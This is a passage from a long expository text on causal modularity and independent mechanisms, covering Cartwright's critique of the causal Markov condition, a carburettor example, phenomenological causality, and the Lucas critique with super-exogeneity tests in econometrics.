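When air pressure falls, the reading on a barometer drops and a storm often follows. An equation that predicts storms from the barometer reading may fit years of records, but it fails if somebody moves the needle by hand, while an equation that predicts storms from air pressure still works. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend a view of causation built on this difference, in which causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Such manipulation seems to require that one equation can change without changing the others. If every way of changing the air pressure also changed the equation for storms, nobody could use that equation to predict what a change in pressure would do.

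In *Causality* (2000), Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, states the requirement in terms of causal graphs. Each parent-child relationship represents a stable and autonomous mechanism, meaning that it is conceivable to change one relationship without changing the others. Requiring that a change be conceivable is weaker than requiring that it be possible with the tools we have.

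Cartwright, in *Causation* (2004), reconstructs the reasoning behind this view. A causal law is supposed to determine unambiguously what happens to the effect when somebody changes the cause and nothing else, except what follows from that change. Such a change must therefore be possible, so on this reasoning every causal system must be modular. Cartwright finds the starting point puzzling because she sees no reason why a law about one effect should also cover what happens when other laws change. She would look for that information in the physical structure that gives rise to all the laws.

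*Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) separates two versions of the requirement. In Pearl's version, one can replace the equation for any variable with a constant. The other version leaves the equations unchanged but gives each variable its own cause, which can move the variable through its whole range and affects other variables only through it. In a structural causal model, the noise terms are these causes. Cartwright calls linear systems of this kind "epistemically convenient" because they make it easy to learn about causes by experiment.

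### From manipulation to the causal Markov condition

Hausman and Woodward use modularity to defend a more technical assumption, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. For example, someone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the barometer from hearing that there is a storm. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data rely on the condition. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who rejects it must also reject the view that causes are useful for manipulating their effects.

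Their argument, in outline, concerns two variables $X$ and $Y$, neither of which causes the other, with the direct causes of $X$ held fixed. If $X$ still varies, something outside the model must be moving it. Suppose this outside influence affects other variables only through $X$. It then amounts to an intervention on $X$. Since $X$ does not cause $Y$, intervening on $X$ does not change $Y$. The remaining variation in $X$ is therefore unrelated to $Y$, as the Markov condition requires.

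Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, argues that the proof is invalid. She also thinks it starts from the wrong premise, because it assumes that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, when it should assume that people can use causes to manipulate effects. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accept that her comments exposed gaps and rebuild the argument. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argues that the new version is still invalid and that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. A different formulation of modularity would make the argument valid, but according to the 2006 paper it probably adds little insight.

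One case on Cartwright's list of exceptions to the Markov condition shows where the reasoning can fail. Suppose a chemical process works on 80% of the days when a factory runs it, and on exactly those days it yields both a product and a by-product. The probability of getting both is 0.8. If the two were independent given that the process ran, it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Yet the factory can filter out the by-product without affecting the product, so the two equations can change separately. If it is pure chance whether the process works, no outside influence determines whether the product appears on a given day, so there is nothing to treat as the intervention that the argument requires.

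Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue that violations like this conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. This expectation is reasonable in a real factory, where an engineer would look for some unrecorded event that decides whether the process works, such as a catalyst reaching the right temperature. Adding that event to the model restores the Markov condition. But the idea that causes are useful for manipulation does not settle whether such an event always exists, which is a question for physics.

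### Four equations and one chamber

A carburettor mixes petrol with air before the mixture burns in an engine. Cartwright takes a verbal description from a popular book by David Macaulay and turns it into equations for the amount of petrol in the chamber. In slightly simplified notation, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
G &:= f(F;\alpha)\,P + \alpha' E,\\
F &:= g(A;\beta),\\
E &:= h(T, A;\gamma),\\
A &:= j(S, V;\sigma).
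\end{aligned}
$$

$G$ is the petrol in the chamber. It comes partly from pumped petrol $P$ and partly from petrol $E$ leaving the emulsion tube, where petrol and air mix. $F$ is the airflow, $A$ is the air pressure in the chamber, and $T$ is the petrol in the tube. The pressure depends on the pistons' suction $S$ and the throttle valve setting $V$.

No coefficient appears in more than one equation, so on paper one could change any of them alone. The difficulty is what determines the coefficients. If $w$ is the shape of the chamber, then

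$$\alpha = \alpha(w,\dots),\quad \alpha' = \alpha'(w,\dots),\quad \beta = \beta(w,\dots),\quad \gamma = \gamma(w,\dots),\quad \sigma = \sigma(w,\dots).$$

All five depend on the shape, and every equation contains at least one of them. An engineer who changes the shape to alter $\beta$ will normally alter the other four too.

The venturi, a narrow passage where air speeds up and its pressure drops, shows how this happens. The low pressure draws petrol out of a nozzle. Cartwright imagines an engineer widening the passage to let more through, so that the car accelerates faster. For a given flow of air, doubling the area halves the air's speed. The drop in pressure is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so it falls to about a quarter. The flow through a nozzle is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure difference, so the air draws out about half as much petrol. The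 engineer has therefore changed a second relation besides the intended one, and the car may well accelerate more slowly.

Cartwright contrasts this with a circuit diagram that Pearl used to illustrate modularity, in which each connection has its own physical mechanism. Separate mechanisms would waste space and material in a carburettor, where much of the design skill lies in getting a single physical feature to do several jobs.

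The carburettor also violates the informational side of the principle of independent mechanisms. Suppose that a single length with twenty patternless digits describes the shape, and that each coefficient follows from this length by a short, invertible formula. Describing the four mechanisms together then takes about 200 fewer bits than describing them separately, for the same reason as with the teacher's curve. Anyone who measures one mechanism precisely enough can calculate the other three.

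But none of these mechanisms changes with the distribution of its inputs. If a cautious driver sells the car to an impatient one, the throttle settings will have a different distribution, but the chamber will keep its shape. So mechanisms can be tied to one another without depending on the distribution of their inputs.

### Can a better model restore modularity?

The simplest repair is to include the shape in the model as a variable, $w$. The airflow equation becomes $F := g(A, w)$, and the others change in the same way. Widening the venturi then gives $w$ a new value but leaves every other mechanism as it was. This is the better model for an engineer who wants to predict the effects of a redesign, but it doesn't prove that modularity is universal. The mechanisms now include laws about how air and petrol flow through a chamber of any shape, and it is hard to see how anybody could change the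 law for air without changing the one for petrol, since both follow from the same physics.

Some parts may also matter to only one equation, and the dots in Cartwright's formulas allow for them. Mechanics tune carburettors by fitting a jet with a larger or smaller hole, which changes how much petrol comes through at a given pressure without changing the chamber. So her statement that none of these laws can change on its own seems too strong for real carburettors, though it may hold for some of the equations.

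Hausman argues that such private factors are always available, because the full cause of anything is so complicated that any two effects will have some causes they do not share. Cartwright answers with the example of a toaster. Bolts join a lever to the rack that holds the bread, and when the toast is ready, the lever moves, opening the rack and breaking the circuit. She asks what could affect the movement of the rack and nothing else. In her view the bolts do not qualify, because they are part of what makes this a toaster of a certain design, rather than a cause operating within it. They also make a poor experimental control. In toasters that match the design, the bolts always hold, so they provide no variation. A real factory will produce some toasters with loose bolts, but the bad shift that left them loose may have misplaced other parts too, so the faults may not be independent.

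This is a good objection to the claim that every effect has its own adjustable cause, but a less convincing one to interventions that replace an equation. Someone could undo the bolts and hold the rack in place, and moving the lever would still break the circuit. Cartwright can reply that a toaster without bolts is a different system with different laws. But a hard intervention always produces a new model, so the same objection would apply to interventions on systems that everyone agrees are modular.

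Defenders of modularity can also say that the intervention need only be possible in principle. Hausman, in a passage that Cartwright quotes, writes that "the possibility of abstract intervention is essential to causation". This helps with another of Cartwright's examples, a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. We can easily imagine one part being different behind the seal. If causation instead required interventions that people could carry out, we would have to conclude, absurdly, that nobody could build such a device or that nothing inside it would cause anything.

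But one can also imagine changing settlement and atmospheric physics together so that the probability of each altitude given the temperature stays fixed. If that counted as a single intervention, an equation with temperature as the cause of altitude would also pass the test. A defender of in-principle interventions therefore needs a rule for what counts as one change, and taking that rule from the causal graph would be circular.

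### Modularity for some systems only

Cartwright does not want to discard modularity. In *Causation* she concludes that some systems have it and others lack it, and that the question "how much would the effect change if we intervened on the cause?" has a clear answer in those that do. She denies that causal knowledge is useless elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter changes some factor $u$, which affects the cause with strength $b$, in order to measure the strength $c$ with which the cause affects an outcome $x_e$. In a linear system, Cartwright shows that

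$$\frac{\Delta x_e}{b\,\Delta u} = c + A,$$

where $A$ is the combined effect of $u$ through all other routes, divided by $b$.

Suppose taking a pill raises the level of a drug in the blood by 2 units, and each unit adds 3 points to a recovery score. Taking the pill also makes the patient feel cared for, which adds another point. The patient gains 7 points, and dividing by 2 gives 3.5 points per unit, which is 0.5 too high. If the pill worked only through the drug, $A$ would be zero. Cartwright argues that the experimenter has to know $A$ in any case, and that zero is just one of its possible values. Doctors usually give a control group a dummy pill and subtract that group's gain, rather than search for a way of delivering the drug that has no psychological effect.

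Pearl and Cartwright debated this after she published *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), which reprints her 2002 paper. He reviewed the book in *Nancy Cartwright on Hunting Causes* (2010). In *Reply To Steel And Pearl* (2010), she wrote that his methods "work for special kinds of problems and for special kinds of systems". Pearl then asked her, in *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"* (2010), for one example, preferably with no more than ten variables, of a causal question that structural causal models cannot express and answer.

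The carburettor does not meet this challenge, because a model with $w$ as a variable can express any question about reshaping the chamber. It raises a different problem, which is that one can change $\beta$ in the original four equations, keep the other coefficients and correctly calculate the result for a carburettor that may be impossible to make. A structural causal model allows more interventions than the system it describes, so whoever uses one has to specify which interventions correspond to real changes, just as anyone claiming a causal abstraction must list the interventions the claim covers.

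### Defining causes by elementary actions

In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (2024), Janzing and Garrido Mejia start from the question of what counts as a single change. They describe a box with several dials and knobs, and ask whether a given knob intervenes on a given dial or moves it only through another dial. The usual definition says that an intervention on a variable affects only that variable and its effects, but to apply it, one must already know what the effects are. The wires inside the box could show which dial a knob acts on, but tracing the wires from the knobs is no easier than tracing those between the dials, and a variable such as gross national product has no wires to trace.

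Janzing and Garrido Mejia define causation in terms of elementary actions, rather than the other way round. They say that $X$ causes $Y$ relative to a set of elementary actions if the set contains only two kinds of action, those that change $p(x)$ but preserve $p(y \mid x)$ and those that preserve $p(x)$ but change $p(y \mid x)$. With more variables, the definition requires that every elementary action changes exactly one conditional in the causal factorisation, and that at least one action changes each conditional. They call this phenomenological causality. It makes the principle of independent mechanisms part of what "cause" means, rather than a claim about causes that might turn out to be false.

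In a ball track example, a child places a ball on a slope at height $X$, and two light barriers further along the track measure its speed $Y$. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. Moving the barriers further along, where the ball has lost some speed, changes $p(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. With height as the cause, each action therefore changes only one mechanism. As with the cities, changing $p(y)$ while preserving $p(x \mid y)$ would require both actions at once, in matching amounts.

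#### Two bank accounts

The definition gives stranger results when no physical process settles the direction. Suppose someone has $S$ euros in a savings account and $T$ euros in a current account, and can do two things: move money between the accounts, or pay money into and out of the current account. Let $N_1$ be the net amount moved into savings and $N_2$ the net amount paid in. If the accounts start with $s_0$ and $t_0$ euros, then

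$$S := s_0 + N_1, \qquad T := (s_0 + t_0 + N_2) - S.$$

A transfer changes $S$ but preserves the relation between the balances, because the total stays the same. A deposit changes the relation but leaves $S$ the same. So the savings balance causes the current balance. LiNGAM, a standard method for finding causal directions from data, gives the same answer if independent coin tosses determine when each action happens.

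Suppose the bank changes its rules so that customers pay money into and out of the savings account instead. By the same reasoning, the current balance now causes the savings balance. A transfer between the accounts, which used to be an intervention on savings, is now an intervention on the current account. If customers can pay into either account, neither causal direction fits the definition, because a transfer and a deposit into savings both change $S$ but lead to different relations between $S$ and $T$. The same problem arises in the other direction.

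Circumstances can also reverse an arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the total amount of food that the rabbits in a hutch eat and the amount that each rabbit eats. When food is plentiful, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, while extra food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

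#### What the definition gains and gives up

One advantage is that people can discuss causes among abstract quantities by stating which actions they have in mind. In a single sale at a cigarette machine, the money goes in before the packet comes out, so the money is the cause. For daily totals, the number of packets sold is the cause of the takings, because persuading smokers not to buy changes both, while a small change in price changes only the takings. Both answers are correct because they concern different variables and actions.

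The definition also fits with ordinary causal models. If independent random devices control the different kinds of action, the variables satisfy the causal Markov condition. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that the idea of an elementary action still applies after one removes variables from the model, as long as no removed variable is a common cause of those that remain. An action that changed only one mechanism in the larger model changes at most one in the smaller model.

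A drawback of this definition is that causal direction no longer depends only on the system. In a long chain of variables, making a different action available at one end can reverse every arrow, which Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit is contrary to the spirit of modularity. They leave open what makes an action elementary, and a set of actions may fit more than one graph. The principle of independent mechanisms also can no longer serve as evidence. Nobody could find an elementary action that changes both a cause and its mechanism, because the variable would then not count as the cause.

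Some empirical content remains, since nothing guarantees that each action people find simple will change only one equation. That is true of the ball track but not of the bank that accepts deposits into both accounts. It is also not true of the carburettor if reshaping the chamber is an elementary action, because reshaping it changes all four equations. Adding $w$ to the model removes that problem, since reshaping the chamber then changes only the distribution of $w$. In these terms, Cartwright is right about the four equations for an engineer who can redesign the chamber. A mechanic who can only change jets and adjust valves has no action that changes all four at once, but may also lack a separate action for each.

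### Noise terms as selectors of mechanisms

In the bank example, a deposit changes the total, and the total determines how the two balances are related. Is it a change in the value of a noise term or a change in the mechanism? Both descriptions are correct. If $E := f(C, N)$, then fixing the noise at a value $n$ leaves a function of $C$ alone,

$$m_n(c) = f(c, n).$$

The noise value therefore selects which function from cause to effect applies to a particular unit.

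When $C$ and $E$ are each 0 or 1, there are only four such functions: always 0, always 1, copy $C$, and reverse $C$. Any noise term, however complicated, amounts to a lottery among these four. In one of the two coin models from the beginning of the report, the coin selects between "always 0" and "always 1", and in the other it selects between "copy" and "reverse". The two models give the same results in every experiment on $C$ because each lottery makes $E$ equal to 1 half the time, whatever the value of $C$.

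If the coin that selects "copy" or "reverse" becomes biased and selects "copy" nine times out of ten, one can say either that the noise has a new distribution or that the mechanism $p(e \mid c)$ has changed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that the difference between these descriptions disappears once the noise selects whole functions. The result of a single toss, however, varies from unit to unit while the mechanism for the population stays the same.

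The class mean in the teacher's curve is also a selector, since it determines the function from a student's score to the grade. Depending on which variables the model includes, a stronger class changes either the mechanism or an input to a fixed mechanism. Anyone who claims that a mechanism depends on the distribution should therefore always list those variables.

### Five properties that people call modularity or independence

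Writers use "modular" and "independent" for at least five properties of a system, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it requires | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional modularity | One can change any mechanism while all the others stay as they are | Every way of changing one mechanism also changes another |
| Informational independence of mechanisms | Exact knowledge of one mechanism does not help anyone guess another | The mechanisms have a much shorter description together than apart |
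| Independence of noise terms | For a given unit, the noise in one equation is no evidence about the noise in another | What the direct causes leave unexplained in one variable is correlated with what they leave unexplained in another |
| Statistical independence of the variables | The value of one variable is no evidence about the value of another | The variables are correlated |
| Separable parts | The machine or network consists of parts with their own material or parameters and few connections | One part does the work of several |

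Two padlocks with the same code show that mechanisms can be separately changeable without being informationally independent. The owner can reset either lock and leave the other alone, but anyone who learns one code knows both. The parts of Cartwright's sealed device can be informationally independent without being separately changeable. If separate people choose the parts at random before the case is sealed, knowing one part gives no information about the others, even though nobody can alter one without disturbing them all.

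The factory with the by-product has interventional modularity but not independent noise terms, because whatever makes the process fail stops both outputs. If the carburettor's equations had small, independent noise terms, the coefficients would still all depend on the shape of the chamber.

People new to causal models most often confuse the independence of mechanisms with the independence of variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, although the mechanisms behind them are independent. Two coins from a faulty mint might have the same odd bias, so measuring one coin's bias reveals the other's, but their tosses are independent once the biases are fixed.

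The noise terms also need separate treatment here. In the model $C := N_C$, $E := 4C + N_E$, the noise terms are independent, but the correlation between $C$ and $E$ is $4/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.97. Dependent noise can also cancel a causal effect. Let $X := N_X$ and $Y := X + N_Y$, where $N_Y = Z - N_X$ and $Z$ is independent of $N_X$. Then $Y$ always equals $Z$, so $X$ and $Y$ are independent, even though $X$ causes $Y$ and the two noise terms are correlated.

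Whether a thing has separable parts depends on how it was built, and those parts need not match the equations that describe it. A mechanic can unscrew the emulsion tube from a carburettor, but the chamber still helps to determine all four equations. In a spreadsheet, by contrast, one can edit the formula in any cell without changing the others, although the same processor calculates them all.

Research on neural networks sometimes combines several of these properties. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) build a network from groups of cells, and each group has its own parameters. At every step the groups compete for the input, only the winners update their state, and the groups exchange little information. The network is built this way because an ordinary network has to learn such a separation. To represent six unrelated processes in separate groups of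 cells, it would have to set five-sixths of its internal connections to exactly zero.

Goyal and colleagues say they mean independence between the descriptions of mechanisms, not between the variables. They acknowledge using "mechanism" both for processes in the world and for the groups of cells meant to model them. Building the groups separately does not guarantee that they will match the processes. Two groups could learn nearly the same function from the same data, so that knowing one would reveal the other, or one group could learn to model two processes. In their experiments, different groups did learn to respond to different patterns, and the network performed better than networks usually do when some of the patterns changed after training.

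## Producers reading prices: a mechanism that adapts to the distribution of its inputs

A carburettor's chamber keeps its shape whether the driver is cautious or impatient, but people can change how they respond to something when they notice it behaving differently. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas modelled producers who respond to the prices they see, with a strength that depends on how much prices in general tend to vary. Their response is therefore a distribution-dependent mechanism.

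### One price with two possible causes

Suppose a baker finds that she can sell bread for 2% more than she expected. If customers want more bread, she should bake more. If all prices have risen by 2%, including those of flour and labour, she has no reason to. Lucas (1973), in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, assumes that producers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. With prices in logarithms, so that small differences are roughly percentages, the model is

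$$P := m + N_P, \qquad R := N_R, \qquad S := P + R.$$

$P$ is the general price level and $m$ is the level producers expected. $R$ is the price of bread relative to other goods, and $S$ is the price the baker sees. The two noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0. The general price level has variance $\sigma^2$ and the relative price has variance $\tau^2$.

The baker knows the surprise $S - m$ and wants to know how much of it is $R$. Her best estimate is a fixed share of the surprise, equal to the covariance of $R$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$, which is $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which she would raise output for each 1% rise in her relative price, if she could see it directly. Her output, measured from its normal level, is then

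$$Y := s\,(S - m), \qquad s = \gamma\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

(Lucas also lets output depend on its own value a year earlier.)

Take $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the slope $s$ is 0.5, so the baker responds to a 2% surprise by baking 1% more. If $\sigma^2 = 9$, the slope is 0.1 and she bakes only 0.2% more. Her oven and the price she sees are the same, but in the second case she has learned that most price rises have nothing to do with bread. The teacher who grades on a curve used only the class mean. The baker measures surprises from the mean, and the variance determines how strongly she reacts to them.

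Relative prices average out across the whole economy, so total output is $s(P - m)$ above normal. Inflation therefore raises output only if it is unexpected, because every producer then mistakes part of it for higher demand for their own goods, even when no relative price has changed.

### Eighteen countries

Lucas tested the model by comparing countries with more and less variable total spending. He treated spending as given from outside, so a surprise 1% rise in spending must be split between higher output and higher prices. If output rises by $s$% for each 1% rise in prices, output accounts for a share $s/(1+s)$ of the extra spending. That share is one third when $s = 0.5$ and one eleventh when $s = 0.1$.

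Lucas estimated the share from annual data for 18 countries between 1951 and 1967. If $\gamma$ and $\tau^2$ are similar across countries, the share should be smaller where spending is more variable. The table shows six of the countries.

| Country | Variance of spending growth | Estimated share going to output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.00014 | 0.665 | 0.290 |
| Sweden | 0.00041 | 0.287 | 0.166 |
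| United States | 0.00064 | 0.910 | 0.086 |
| Canada | 0.00139 | 0.759 | 0.064 |
| Argentina | 0.01555 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| Paraguay | 0.03450 | 0.022 | 0.079 |

An extra 1% of spending was associated with an extra 0.91% of output in the same year in the United States, but with almost none in Argentina. The estimates for the sixteen countries with fairly stable prices lie between 0.287 and 0.910, far above those for Argentina and Paraguay. Lucas remarks that the American trade-off between inflation and output is favourable "as long as it remains unused".

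He also concedes that the sample amounts to only two "points", with Argentina and Paraguay at one and the other sixteen countries at the other. Among those sixteen, the correlation between his two sets of figures is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. Canada, for example, has the most variable spending of the sixteen and the third-highest share.

Another problem is that spending growth is by definition the sum of output growth and inflation. If the two vary for unrelated reasons, regressing output growth on spending growth gives a coefficient equal to the variance of output growth divided by the sum of both variances. With an output growth variance of 1, the coefficient is 0.91 if the variance of inflation is 0.1, and 0.01 if it is 99. These numbers are close to the American and Argentine estimates, although nobody in this example has learned anything from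 prices. Lucas avoids the problem by assuming, mainly for convenience, a form of demand in which supply has no effect on total spending.

Ball, Mankiw and Romer (1988), in *The New Keynesian Economics and the Output-Inflation Trade-off*, accept Lucas's pattern but explain it by how often firms change prices. Changing a price has a small cost, so firms put it off. The profit a firm loses by keeping an outdated price is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between that price and the best one. The gap is about twice as large after a year of 10% inflation as after a year of 5%, so the loss is about four times as large. Firms facing high or erratic inflation therefore change their prices more often, and extra spending raises prices before it can raise output.

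In Lucas's model, steady inflation at a higher, fully expected rate leaves the slope unchanged, but Ball and colleagues predict that it lowers the slope. They report evidence for this both across countries and over time. Over three decades in the United States, the correlation between inflation and output growth changed from positive to negative. *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff* attributes a significant part of this change to supply shocks, such as higher energy prices, and to the variability of inflation. An oil shock can raise prices and reduce output even if producers interpret prices exactly as before.

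Given these tests, it is still likely that the response to spending depends on how prices behave, but less likely that Lucas identified the only reason. Firms that reprice more often also have a mechanism that depends on the distribution of its inputs, but their cost of changing a price stays the same.

### Autonomy and the car throttle

In the 1930s, economists were already discussing relations that break down under new conditions. Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous if it survives changes elsewhere in the economy, and discussed the idea in *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938), a memorandum for the League of Nations. Trygve Haavelmo developed it in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), a chapter of his book-length essay on probability in economics.

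Haavelmo imagines testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting relation may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it explains nothing about how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

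A simplified version shows why. Let the engine's force be $aG$, where $G$ is the throttle position, and let the drag be $bV$, where $V$ is the speed. The car reaches its top speed when the two are equal, so $V = (a/b)\,G$. A roof rack increases $b$, which changes the relation between throttle and speed but not the one between throttle and force. Haavelmo calls a relation that combines several others, such as $V = (a/b)\,G$, confluent. A confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines, and is usually less so.

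The baker's slope is confluent in this sense. It combines how she would respond to a known relative price with how she estimates that price, and the estimate depends on $\sigma^2$.

Haavelmo measures a relation's autonomy by the range of possible economies in which it would hold. A relation with little autonomy can still fit for decades if nobody disturbs the things it depends on. He also argues that economists need factual knowledge to separate autonomous relations from the confluent ones derived from them, because no purely mathematical test can do it. He calls constructing autonomous relations "an art".

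The word soon acquired a second meaning. In a discussion printed in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, Herman Wold distinguished Frisch's idea of a quantity that stays the same when other things change from Tjalling Koopmans's idea of a relation that one can move from one model to another. A mechanic fitting an engine to a different chassis relies on both, since the engine must still produce the same force at each throttle position.

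### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) turned the problem of autonomy into a general objection to how economists compared policies. Economists estimated equations from past data, then used them to calculate the effect of a new tax or rate of money growth. But many of those equations describe people's decisions, and the best decision depends on how prices, taxes and incomes behave. A new policy changes that behaviour, so it also changes the equations economists use to evaluate it.

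Suppose producers expect 2% inflation a year and the slope is 0.5. A central bank observes that output is 1% above normal in years when inflation reaches 4%, so it decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Producers come to expect 4%, the surprise disappears and output returns to normal. If the bank then makes inflation erratic to keep surprising them, $\sigma^2$ rises and the slope falls too. The equation that fit the data under the old policy therefore doesn't correctly predict output under either new one.

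A tax example illustrates how large the errors can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how American tax credits affected investment, implicitly treating each credit as permanent. A firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has an additional reason to invest now. Lucas considers a credit that lasts a year on average, with gaps averaging five years, and assumes a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. The credit's immediate effect on investment is then about 4.5 times as large as it would be if firms expected the credit to be permanent. He assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and expects more realistic delays to reduce the ratio somewhat.

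Lucas accepts that such models can forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept refitting their equations to recent data, so they could follow slow changes in people's behaviour without explaining them. A good record under one policy is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will predict under another.

### Making the learning rule the stable mechanism

Lucas's repair is to model how people's responses depend on policy. Let $x_t$ be the policy variable, such as the tax rate in year $t$, and let $y_t$ be the state of the economy. The proposed structure is

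$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are noise. The quantities $\lambda$ describe the policy rule, while $\theta(\lambda)$ describes how people behave under it. The economist has to estimate the whole function from $\lambda$ to $\theta$, rather than a single value of $\theta$.

For the baker, this function is the formula for $s$. A model that includes $\sigma^2$ as an input has the same mechanism under both policies, and an economist who knows $\gamma$ and $\tau^2$ can calculate the slope of 0.1 before anyone has experienced the erratic policy. Counting the teacher's look at the class average as part of the grading rule likewise gave a stable mechanism with more inputs.

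*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early application to two existing models of the American economy. The method simulates different constant rates of money growth and lets people's expectations adjust to each rate, instead of keeping the expectations they formed under the old policy.

The repair works only if people understand the new policy. Lucas accepts that if a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people will find out gradually and economists may be unable to predict their response. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a deeper objection by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, who showed that Lucas's own critique applies to the repair. People with rational expectations should expect governments to change their rules sometimes and will allow for this in advance,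 so an economist cannot assume that everyone thought the old rule would last forever. Grossman proposes also modelling how governments choose policies.

Economists often call quantities such as $\gamma$ "deep parameters", hoping that policy does not affect them. Lucas expected $\gamma$ to be fairly stable over time and among economies at a similar level of development, and saw no reason for $\tau^2$ to vary systematically with demand policy. The evidence gives this only limited support. If average inflation affects the slope, as Ball and colleagues found, a forecaster who puts only the variances into the formula will mispredict the effects of some policy changes. Loungani and Razin found that output responded less in countries with stricter capital controls, even after allowing for average inflation and the variability of demand.

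Both studies explain the slope as a whole, so neither shows that $\gamma$ itself changed. But they do suggest that the formula omits something. The cost of changing a price may be a better candidate for a deep parameter than the frequency of price changes, which some earlier models took as given. But new technology could change that cost too. Haavelmo had already noted that there may always be a more basic system beneath the one an economist treats as fundamental.

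### Testing for super-exogeneity

Economists also wanted a way to check whether a particular equation would survive a change in its inputs. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, a working paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 1983, supplied the standard terms. Suppose an economist wants to explain $y$ by $z$. The joint distribution splits into a conditional part, with parameters $\phi_1$, and a part for $z$ alone, with parameters $\phi_2$:

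$$p(y, z) = p(y \mid z;\, \phi_1)\; p(z;\, \phi_2).$$

If the economist can learn everything of interest from the conditional part without modelling $z$, then $z$ is weakly exogenous. It is super-exogenous if, in addition, $\phi_1$ stays the same when an intervention changes $\phi_2$. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write this as

$$\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \phi_2} = 0$$

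for every change in a stated class of interventions. They add that no relation can survive every possible change, so the class must be part of the claim.

An example shows how the Lucas critique appears in a regression. Suppose workers set their wage increase $y$ equal to the inflation $m$ that they expect, plus a shock. The shock tends to be positive when inflation $z$ turns out higher than expected, by 0.5 points for each point of surprise. Then

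$$E[y \mid z] = m + 0.5\,(z - m) = 0.5\,m + 0.5\,z.$$

While workers expect 2% inflation, an economist estimates the wage equation as $1 + 0.5z$. When a new policy leads workers to expect 6%, the equation becomes $3 + 0.5z$. Inflation is not super-exogenous, because the intercept of the wage equation depends on the mean of inflation.

Hendry and Santos propose a two-stage test. They first model $z$ by itself and look for dates when it departs from its usual behaviour. They give each observation its own indicator variable, add the indicators in blocks because there are too many to fit at once, and keep the statistically significant ones. They then add these indicators to the equation for $y$. If $z$ is super-exogenous, knowing when its behaviour changed should not help to predict $y$ once $z$ is in the equation. In the example, the date of the new inflation policy would still help to predict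 wages, so the test should reject super-exogeneity.

Such tests detect changes in averages well but most other changes poorly. In one simulation, Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient of a two-variable system for the last quarter of the sample but kept the long-run means the same. A standard test for breaks detected the change in fewer than 15% of trials. When they instead moved the intercepts by five standard deviations of the noise for a single period, the test detected the change almost every time.

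This matters for Lucas's model because a change in $\sigma^2$ alters the slope of the response to price surprises, and those surprises average zero. A fall in the slope from 0.5 to 0.1 could therefore easily go undetected. Economists who fail to reject super-exogeneity learn something if the mean of $z$ moved a lot during their sample, but not much if only its variance did.

Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, complains that the original definition is ambiguous because it refers to the parameters of probability distributions, which one can choose in different ways. For two binary variables, one choice makes every parameter of $p(y \mid x)$ appear in $p(x)$ as well, while another choice separates them completely. He argues that the idea behind super-exogeneity is just

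$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x),$$

meaning that intervening on $x$ and observing it lead to the same prediction.

Pearl is right that the answer should not depend on notation, but his formula leaves out part of what economists wanted. In the example of the teacher who grades on a curve, suppose that nothing else affects both scores and grades. If an experimenter changes one student's score in a large class, the class mean barely moves, and the student's grade can be predicted from the grades of other students with that score. Pearl's equation holds for this intervention. If everybody's score rises, the teacher subtracts a larger mean and the old prediction fails. The policies Lucas had in mind are usually of the second kind, because they change the prices or taxes that a whole population faces.

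### Arrows between mechanisms

An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this kind of dependence. It contains an arrow from the price to the baker's output whether or not her slope depends on the variance of prices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives every variable $V$ a second node, $\tilde V$, which represents its mechanism. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first mechanism changes the second with all other mechanisms held fixed.

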